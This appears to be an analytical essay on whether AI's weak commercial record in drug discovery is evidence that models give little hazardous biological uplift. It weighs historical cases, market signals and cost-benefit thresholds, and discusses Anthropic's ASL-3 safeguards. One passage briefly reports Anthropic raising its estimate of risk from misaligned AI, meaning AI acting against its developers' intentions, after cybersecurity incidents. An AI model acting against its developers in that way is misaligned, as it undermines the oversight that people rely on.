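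The Soviet case is a reason not to use commercial weakness to judge a state that directs its own scientists. Private drug companies that can buy access to an AI model are in a different position, so the case doesn't justify dismissing their results. The Soviet programme was large, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of how long one site struggled to repeat another's work is a reason not to treat its size as success.

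### Money that ran ahead of results

Commercial signals can also make a technology look stronger than it is. Venture capital investment in AI drug companies peaked in 2021 at about $1.8 billion across more than 40 deals, according to *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (Rogelberg, 2025). Investors evidently expected these companies to produce better drugs fairly soon. Five years later, no drug that AI discovered or designed has full FDA approval.

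Investment then fell. By September 2025, that year's total was about half the 2021 peak, from fewer than 20 deals. BenevolentAI had left the Amsterdam stock exchange, and Recursion had shelved three drugs after a merger. An observer could easily have concluded that the technology had failed, and some results were poor. A mid-stage trial of one Recursion drug found it safe but gave little evidence that it worked, and the company's shares fell by more than 10%.

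But Scott Schoenhaus, an analyst whom Rogelberg interviewed, attributed most of the decline to high interest rates and political uncertainty, which had hurt the whole biotechnology industry. The comparison is also between less than nine months of 2025 and a full year. At the same pace, the 2025 total would have been about $1.3 billion, a fall closer to 30% than 50%.

Funding therefore misled in both directions. Cheap money and pandemic-era enthusiasm raised it in 2021, and expensive money lowered it later, while the underlying tools probably improved throughout. As an indicator of capability, it fails the fourth premise, because it registers what investors hope for and what borrowing costs. (The disowned MIT paper benefited from a similar appetite for good news.)

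### Developers who felt faster

Customers can misjudge how much a tool helps them, though their opinions ought to be better evidence than investors'. In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they already knew well. For each of 246 tasks, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took them 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

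Anyone relying on the programmers' reports would have got the direction of the effect wrong. A subscription count would have been no better, since people who feel faster will presumably keep paying.

In February 2026, METR reported a follow-up with newer tools that, unlike its original trial, suggested AI saved programmers time. Programmers from that trial now finished tasks in about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in about 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because some programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and others held back the tasks where they most wanted to use it. Their reluctance may have been a better sign of AI's usefulness than their estimates had been a year earlier, but it also made the measurement less reliable.

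The original trial was accurate about the tools it tested, but it was outdated within months. Some people still cite it as proof that AI slows programmers down, though the capability it measured has since changed a great deal. The Active Site trial of biology novices will also become outdated, if it hasn't already.

METR's results are also a reason not to treat contract renewals for GPT-Rosalind as strong evidence that the model helps experiments succeed. Renewals would show that scientists like it, but finding out whether it helps would require laboratory records.

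### The secret that a share price gave away

In 1954, Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, wanted to know which material the United States was using as fuel in its new hydrogen bombs. His colleagues who knew wouldn't tell him. Alchian looked up companies that produced the plausible candidates and compared their share prices. The Lithium Corporation of America stood out, so he wrote a memo naming lithium. He was right, and the authorities had the memo destroyed.

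Joseph Newhard (2014) reconstructed the analysis from public records in *The stock market speaks*. The United States tested the new fuel in the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954. Within three weeks, Lithium Corporation's shares had risen 48%. They ended the month up 28% and the year up 461%, well ahead of the other candidates and the wider market.

Conditions were unusually good for identifying the material from share prices. Alchian already knew that the bomb existed, so he only had to choose among a few materials. The government needed a lot of the material, and a small listed company stood to profit from supplying it. Some people must have known or guessed enough to buy the shares. Newhard also knew the answer when he reconstructed Alchian's work, and one company's shares can rise for several reasons, though it would be quite a coincidence for the right company to stand out so clearly.

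If no share price had risen, however, Alchian could not have ruled out a bomb, because the government might have bought the material from a privately held company or used its own stockpile.

It is hard to find a counterpart to Lithium Corporation for hazardous uplift, because no listed company earns more when someone becomes better able to cause harm. Makers of vaccines or protective equipment might gain if investors expected attacks, but their shares also respond to every natural outbreak. The nearest recent parallel is the jump in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks shares, but that followed a public warning, so the information was no longer secret.

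### Interest rates and AI shares

Unlike drug approvals and sales, share prices and bond yields reflect what investors expect, so they could in principle signal a capability years before any product appeared. If investors are good at forecasting and don't expect such a capability, perhaps none is coming.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish (2023) made the most careful argument of this kind in *AGI and the EMH*. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect available information.) They looked at real interest rates, meaning rates after subtracting inflation. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save for the future. If they expect AI to kill them, they also have less reason to save. Either way, borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings, and long-term rates should rise. A standard approximation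 is

*r* = ρ + θ*g* + δ

where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer having things sooner, *g* is expected growth in consumption, θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, and δ is the yearly probability of extinction.

Suppose ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and growth is 2%. With no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 30% a year, it would be 31%. If they expected 2% growth but a 10% yearly chance of extinction, it would be 13%. Actual long-term real rates in the United States were below 2% when Chow and colleagues wrote. The formula tends to overstate ordinary rates, but a jump that large would still be visible after any plausible correction. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within about 30 years.

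The interest-rate argument has the merit of covering both utopia and disaster, since expecting either should raise rates. However, people who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which would push rates down. Few investors can afford to bet for decades on an outcome that most of the market ignores, and nobody would survive to collect on a bet on extinction. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) also found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that long-term yields typically fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. According to the argument's formula, this means that investors responded to more capable models by expecting less growth or less danger, which most people would not have predicted.

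Even if the argument works for transformative AI, it hardly applies to hazardous uplift, because interest rates could stay flat whether or not AI helps people make weapons. Suppose a model added a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of human extinction. The formula implies that interest rates would rise by 0.1 percentage points, and long-term rates often move by more than that in a week. An attack that killed thousands of people would barely change how much the world saves.

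Share prices are even less direct evidence about whether AI has dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry. On 5 November 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell by 5.5% (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Someone looking for signs that AI had disappointed could easily have cited these falls.

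Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), tied the November fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. US spending on computing for AI had grown fast, from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, according to the paper on GDP statistics that Clark summarises. Investors can think this is too much without thinking the models are weak. In roughly the same months that AI shares were falling, Anthropic and OpenAI were finding weaknesses in cryptography that mathematicians had missed.

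Direct forecasts avoid some of these problems, since people can state what they expect AI to do without guessing who will profit. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of such forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

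In Todd's figures, AI revenue beat expectations by a modest amount, while scores on a mathematics benchmark beat them by a factor of almost three. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected AI to score 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but models had scored 94% by September. The two forecasts came from different people, so the comparison is imperfect.

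Over those 18 months, markets and forecasters erred mostly by expecting too little of AI, which is a reason for caution about relying on them for reassurance about biology. But growth in revenue and progress in mathematics don't require waiting for living cells, as laboratory work often does, so the same people could turn out to have expected too much of AI in the laboratory.

### How far to trust these cases

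People remember these cases because they are striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often commercial signals mislead. Cases where weak commercial activity correctly suggested that a technology didn't work are less likely to be written about. In 1989, for example, two chemists announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. No company has ever sold electricity from cold fusion, because it doesn't work. There may be a hundred such cases for every Manhattan Project, or only a few.

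These cases show how each premise can fail, but not how often. To estimate that, someone would have to list technologies that people once considered dangerous, choosing them without knowing how they turned out, and compare each one's commercial results with what it could do.

| Case | Signal and the estimate it suggested | What turned out to be true | Premise that failed or held |
|---|---|---|---|
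| Cryptography, 2026 | Companies planned to change encryption over several years, so there was no hurry | Unreleased models had found weaknesses | Adoption failed, because no customer had the models |
| Finding software flaws, 2025–26 | Many worthless AI bug reports, so AI was a nuisance | AI could find and exploit flaws in a wide range of software | The most visible indicator failed, but the best results were informative |
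| Nuclear fission, 1945 | No nuclear electricity on sale, so no useful capability | Weapons came about a decade before commercial power | Industry did not benefit first |
| Soviet biological weapons | Shortages of medicine, so little biological capability | A very large secret programme | Adoption failed, because the state put weapons first |
| AI drug funding, 2021 | Record investment, so better drugs soon | No approved AI-discovered drug five years later | The indicator failed, because it followed hopes and interest rates |
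| METR's programmers, 2025 | They felt 20% faster, so AI was helping | They were 19% slower, though newer tools probably help | The indicator failed, because users misjudged their speed |
| Lithium shares, 1954 | One company's shares soared, so the bomb used lithium | It did | The indicator held, because the price reflected secret demand |
| Interest rates, 2023 | Low long-term rates, so no transformative AI for about 30 years | Not yet known | The indicator could not register hazardous uplift |
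| AI shares, autumn 2026 | A sharp fall, so AI had disappointed | Capabilities kept growing | The indicator failed, because it followed expected profits |

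## What a weak signal should change in safety decisions

A developer has to choose a model's safeguards before anyone knows for certain whether the model is dangerous. A simple threshold rule can guide the choice. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives hazardous uplift, *A* the loss that a precaution would avert if it does, and *C* the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worth taking when

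*p* × *A* > *C*

or, put another way, when *p* is greater than *C*/*A*, the break-even probability. Evidence from industry therefore changes the decision only if it moves *p* from one side of the break-even point to the other.

Suppose a model with hazardous uplift adds a 1-in-500 yearly chance of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $2 billion a year. If safeguards prevent half of it, *A* is $1 billion. The table compares three precautions, assuming for simplicity that each averts the same loss. It uses three probabilities: 30%, the earlier starting point; 29%, the estimate after no disruption if adoption is slow; and 9%, the estimate after no disruption if the indicator is highly sensitive.

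| Precaution | Yearly cost | Break-even probability | Worth it at 30%? | At 29%? | At 9%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter on weapons questions | $20 million | 2% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blocking most professional biology | $200 million | 20% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Withholding the model | $500 million | 50% | No | No | No |

The fall from 30% to 29% would matter only for a precaution that costs between $290 million and $300 million. The fall to 9% would matter for many more precautions, but it requires an indicator with 80% sensitivity, and drug approvals are far less sensitive than that for recent models. The absence argument is strongest on help for experts designing something new, so it is more likely to change the decision there. With fast adoption, it lowered the probability from 30% to about 18%, just below the break-even point for the broad block.

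The damage an attack could do matters as much as the downside of blocking. If the attack would do ten times the damage, the broad block is worthwhile at any probability above 2%, so a 9% probability would still justify it. This reasoning would justify any restriction if the possible outcome were bad enough. But restrictions can also cause deaths. More than 188,000 people die of cancer every week, according to Transformer. If blocking biologists caused a one-month delay in an advance that would prevent 1% of those deaths, about 8,000 more people would die.

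A safeguard's cost also depends on how capable the model is. If dangerous skills are also useful, as the absence argument assumes, blocking a dangerous model will tend to cost biologists more than blocking a harmless one. Suppose the broad block costs $300 million a year if the model is dangerous and $50 million if it isn't. The break-even probability of danger is then about 7%, so a fall to 9% would not justify lifting the block. Anyone who cites AI's weak results in the drug industry as a sign that models are harmless should also accept that blocking those models has probably cost the industry little so far.

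### What a test is worth

The same example shows how much a developer should pay for better evidence. If adoption is slow, news from industry has no value for the decision about the $200 million block, because the block is worthwhile whether or not disruption appears. The probability of hazardous uplift is 52% if disruption appears and 29% if it doesn't.

Suppose a test detects real uplift 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. Without the test, the developer imposes the block and gains a net $100 million on average. With the test, it imposes the block only after a positive result, which happens 31% of the time, and its average net gain rises to $178 million. The test is therefore worth up to $78 million. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, though it was less sensitive than this hypothetical test. Its result lowers the probability that AI doubled novices' chances of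 success from 30% to between 15% and 22%, depending on the calculation, which may or may not be low enough to justify lifting the block.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had to make this kind of choice in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Under its policy at the time, the third level of protection, ASL-3, was meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established whether Opus 4 was that capable. It applied ASL-3 protections anyway, explaining that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (quoted by Ho and Berg). It had been able to decide that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them.

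The policy required Anthropic to apply stricter protections to any model that had reached the threshold or that it had not yet found to be far enough below it. Uncertainty was therefore a reason for more protection. Someone who thought the lack of AI-designed drugs meant the risk was slightly lower would have had no reason to decide differently, because a small reduction does not clearly rule out that a model has reached the threshold.

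The precautions also had fairly modest drawbacks. The new filters were meant to block long, detailed help with weapons work, not single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic expected them to need only moderate extra computing power, though they would sometimes block legitimate questions. It also added more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. Acting early let the company practise with these measures before it was sure it needed them, and it said it might remove or adjust them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

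Ho and Berg found no strong evidence in developers' tests that language models could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon, but still concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in taking precautions. The tests had left the danger plausible, which is enough to justify a precaution that imposes little burden. Physical laboratory trials would be most likely to persuade sceptics, but Ho and Berg thought that developers would struggle to run them reliably and often, so requiring them might be too strict a standard.

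The Active Site trial later found little benefit to novices from models of about the same age, so the protections may have prevented less harm than Anthropic feared. Nobody had that result in May 2025, so it doesn't make the decision a mistake. In February 2026, Anthropic still had "high uncertainty" about whether its protected models met the threshold, and by July it was committed to maintaining or strengthening the protections. Its newer models are more capable, which is a good reason to keep the protections. Still, anyone considering a provisional safeguard should allow for the chance that it will stay in place for years.

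### What Anthropic counts as evidence

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, defines its thresholds for known and new chemical and biological weapons by what a model would enable people to do. Neither definition refers to drug approvals, sales or any other commercial result.

Anthropic's assessment of new weapons in February 2026 relied on tests and expert opinion, not commercial results. On questions about creatively engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4.6 scored 0.60, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs. Specialists who spent two days questioning it found that it sped up and broadened research but did not consistently produce original ideas. The report listed scientists' use of Claude as a benefit, with more than 10,000 of them using its research tools in the previous 28 days. The September judgment about Mythos 5.1 and new weapons also followed automated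 tests and tests with people, according to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*.

Anthropic does use real-world results to judge a different risk, that AI will automate research. A model can cross the threshold for this risk if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Output is sensible evidence here because Anthropic can observe its own laboratory without waiting ten years for a drug approval, and because faster progress is itself what Anthropic is worried about.

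In its August report, Anthropic also considered whether AI was speeding up research in other fields. According to thezvi, one person estimated that AI had made robotics research 10% faster, while others estimated that language models had not yet changed the biotechnology development cycle much. The reasons given were physical bottlenecks and a failure to rethink how the work is done. So Anthropic has collected evidence of weak impact in biology, but it presented this evidence in a section on automated research, separate from its assessment of weapons.

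METR (2026) used a version of the absence argument when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. METR thought the report's evidence was inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". But METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It cited later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

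For most fields, it is reasonable to treat a lack of reports as some evidence that no model can do the work of a large, top-tier research team, since such a model would be hard to miss. METR also didn't rely on this evidence alone. However, Anthropic's examples of key fields include weapons development, and a team that had automated its weapons research would be unlikely to announce it.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low" after several cybersecurity incidents. Commercial results in biology could prompt a similar reassessment. A sudden improvement in drug discovery would be a good reason to run another uplift trial immediately, but continued slow progress would not justify canceling one.

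### Who has to prove what

*Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, by an anonymous biologist, argues that "the burden of proof lies rightfully upon the claimant". All technology can do harm as well as good, so anyone who wants strong regulation of AI should have to show that its harms are unusually large relative to its benefits. The biologist thinks history favours a presumption of safety for products that private companies build to satisfy customers, unlike nuclear weapons, which governments built to kill people. The United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and fares fell while flying stayed safe. It also once classed cryptography as a munition, a restriction that few people now remember.

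The biologist also complains that outsiders can't check the evidence. Anthropic publishes scores from its biological tests but often not the questions, the settings or the model's answers. The biologist warns that if every new model had the safeguards that Fable 5 had at launch, people couldn't ask about their own health or coursework, and a potentially major source of new treatments might develop more slowly.

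Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or used. He wants the government to be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if it concludes from a third-party assessment that the risks are unacceptable. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that the new obligations should apply to companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company's commercial size would therefore help determine whether the rules applied to it, though a small company could also build a dangerous model. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

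Amodei's proposal puts less of the burden of proof on developers than Anthropic's policy does. As worded, his proposal would let the government block a model only after somebody finds its risks unacceptable. Under the industry-wide recommendations in Anthropic's policy, the developer of a model that has crossed a weapons threshold should make "a strong argument" that the model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Third-party assessment would also partly answer the biologist's complaint about secrecy, because an independent assessor could examine tests that are too sensitive to publish.

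In August 2026, Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", as Transformer reported. He thinks AI is already risky enough to regulate and will soon produce many effective treatments. Someone making the absence argument might welcome his concession, but he didn't conclude that the models were weak or harmless.

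Amodei and the biologist each make a forecast that is in tension with the policy they favor. If AI is about to produce many new treatments, as Amodei expects, restricting it could lead to a great many deaths. Restricting a model would delay medicine less if slow experiments are the main obstacle, as the biologist argues. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* somewhat supports the biologist's view. It reports that Claude can design proteins to bind to chosen targets at least as well as leading experts, but that many parts of speeding up drug development depend more on policy and operational obstacles than on scientific ability.

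The biologist also argues that restrictions would delay access to such capabilities by less than a year, because Chinese models would catch up. If so, restrictions would prevent less harm, but they would also be less of a burden on scientists, who could switch to those models.

More evidence might not settle the dispute, because people also disagree about how much a restriction would cost and how much harm it would avert. Suppose a critic and a supporter of restrictions both think there is a 20% chance that a model gives hazardous uplift. The critic thinks a restriction would cost $200 million and avert $500 million of harm if the model is dangerous, so the break-even probability is 40%. The supporter thinks it would cost $50 million and avert $2 billion, so the break-even probability is 2.5%. They will disagree about the restriction as long as their shared estimate is between those two figures.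 To persuade the supporter to drop it, a lack of commercial disruption would have to be about a tenth as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is not. That is a likelihood ratio of 0.1, the usual standard for strong evidence.

Even people who would benefit from faster medical progress may accept some delay. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley, has a genetic mutation that gives her about a one-in-four chance of breast cancer. She wrote that she would "wait a little longer for a cure" if society approached AI more carefully as a result. Someone else with the same risk could reasonably prefer not to wait.

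The two sides also disagree about whether progress will be gradual enough to leave time to react. Anthropic argues that rare catastrophes give few early warnings, so it tries to prevent them instead of learning from each one. Evidence also arrives late. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 meeting where one participant said the research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022.

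Some precautions are easier to agree on because they are useful even if AI gives no uplift. Participants at the meeting favoured several layers of protection, including better outbreak detection and preparation, which would also help against natural diseases. These measures can have a low break-even probability, but only if they work. For example, BioWatch, a US government programme to detect biological attacks on cities, often gave false alarms because of naturally occurring microbes, which made people trust it less.
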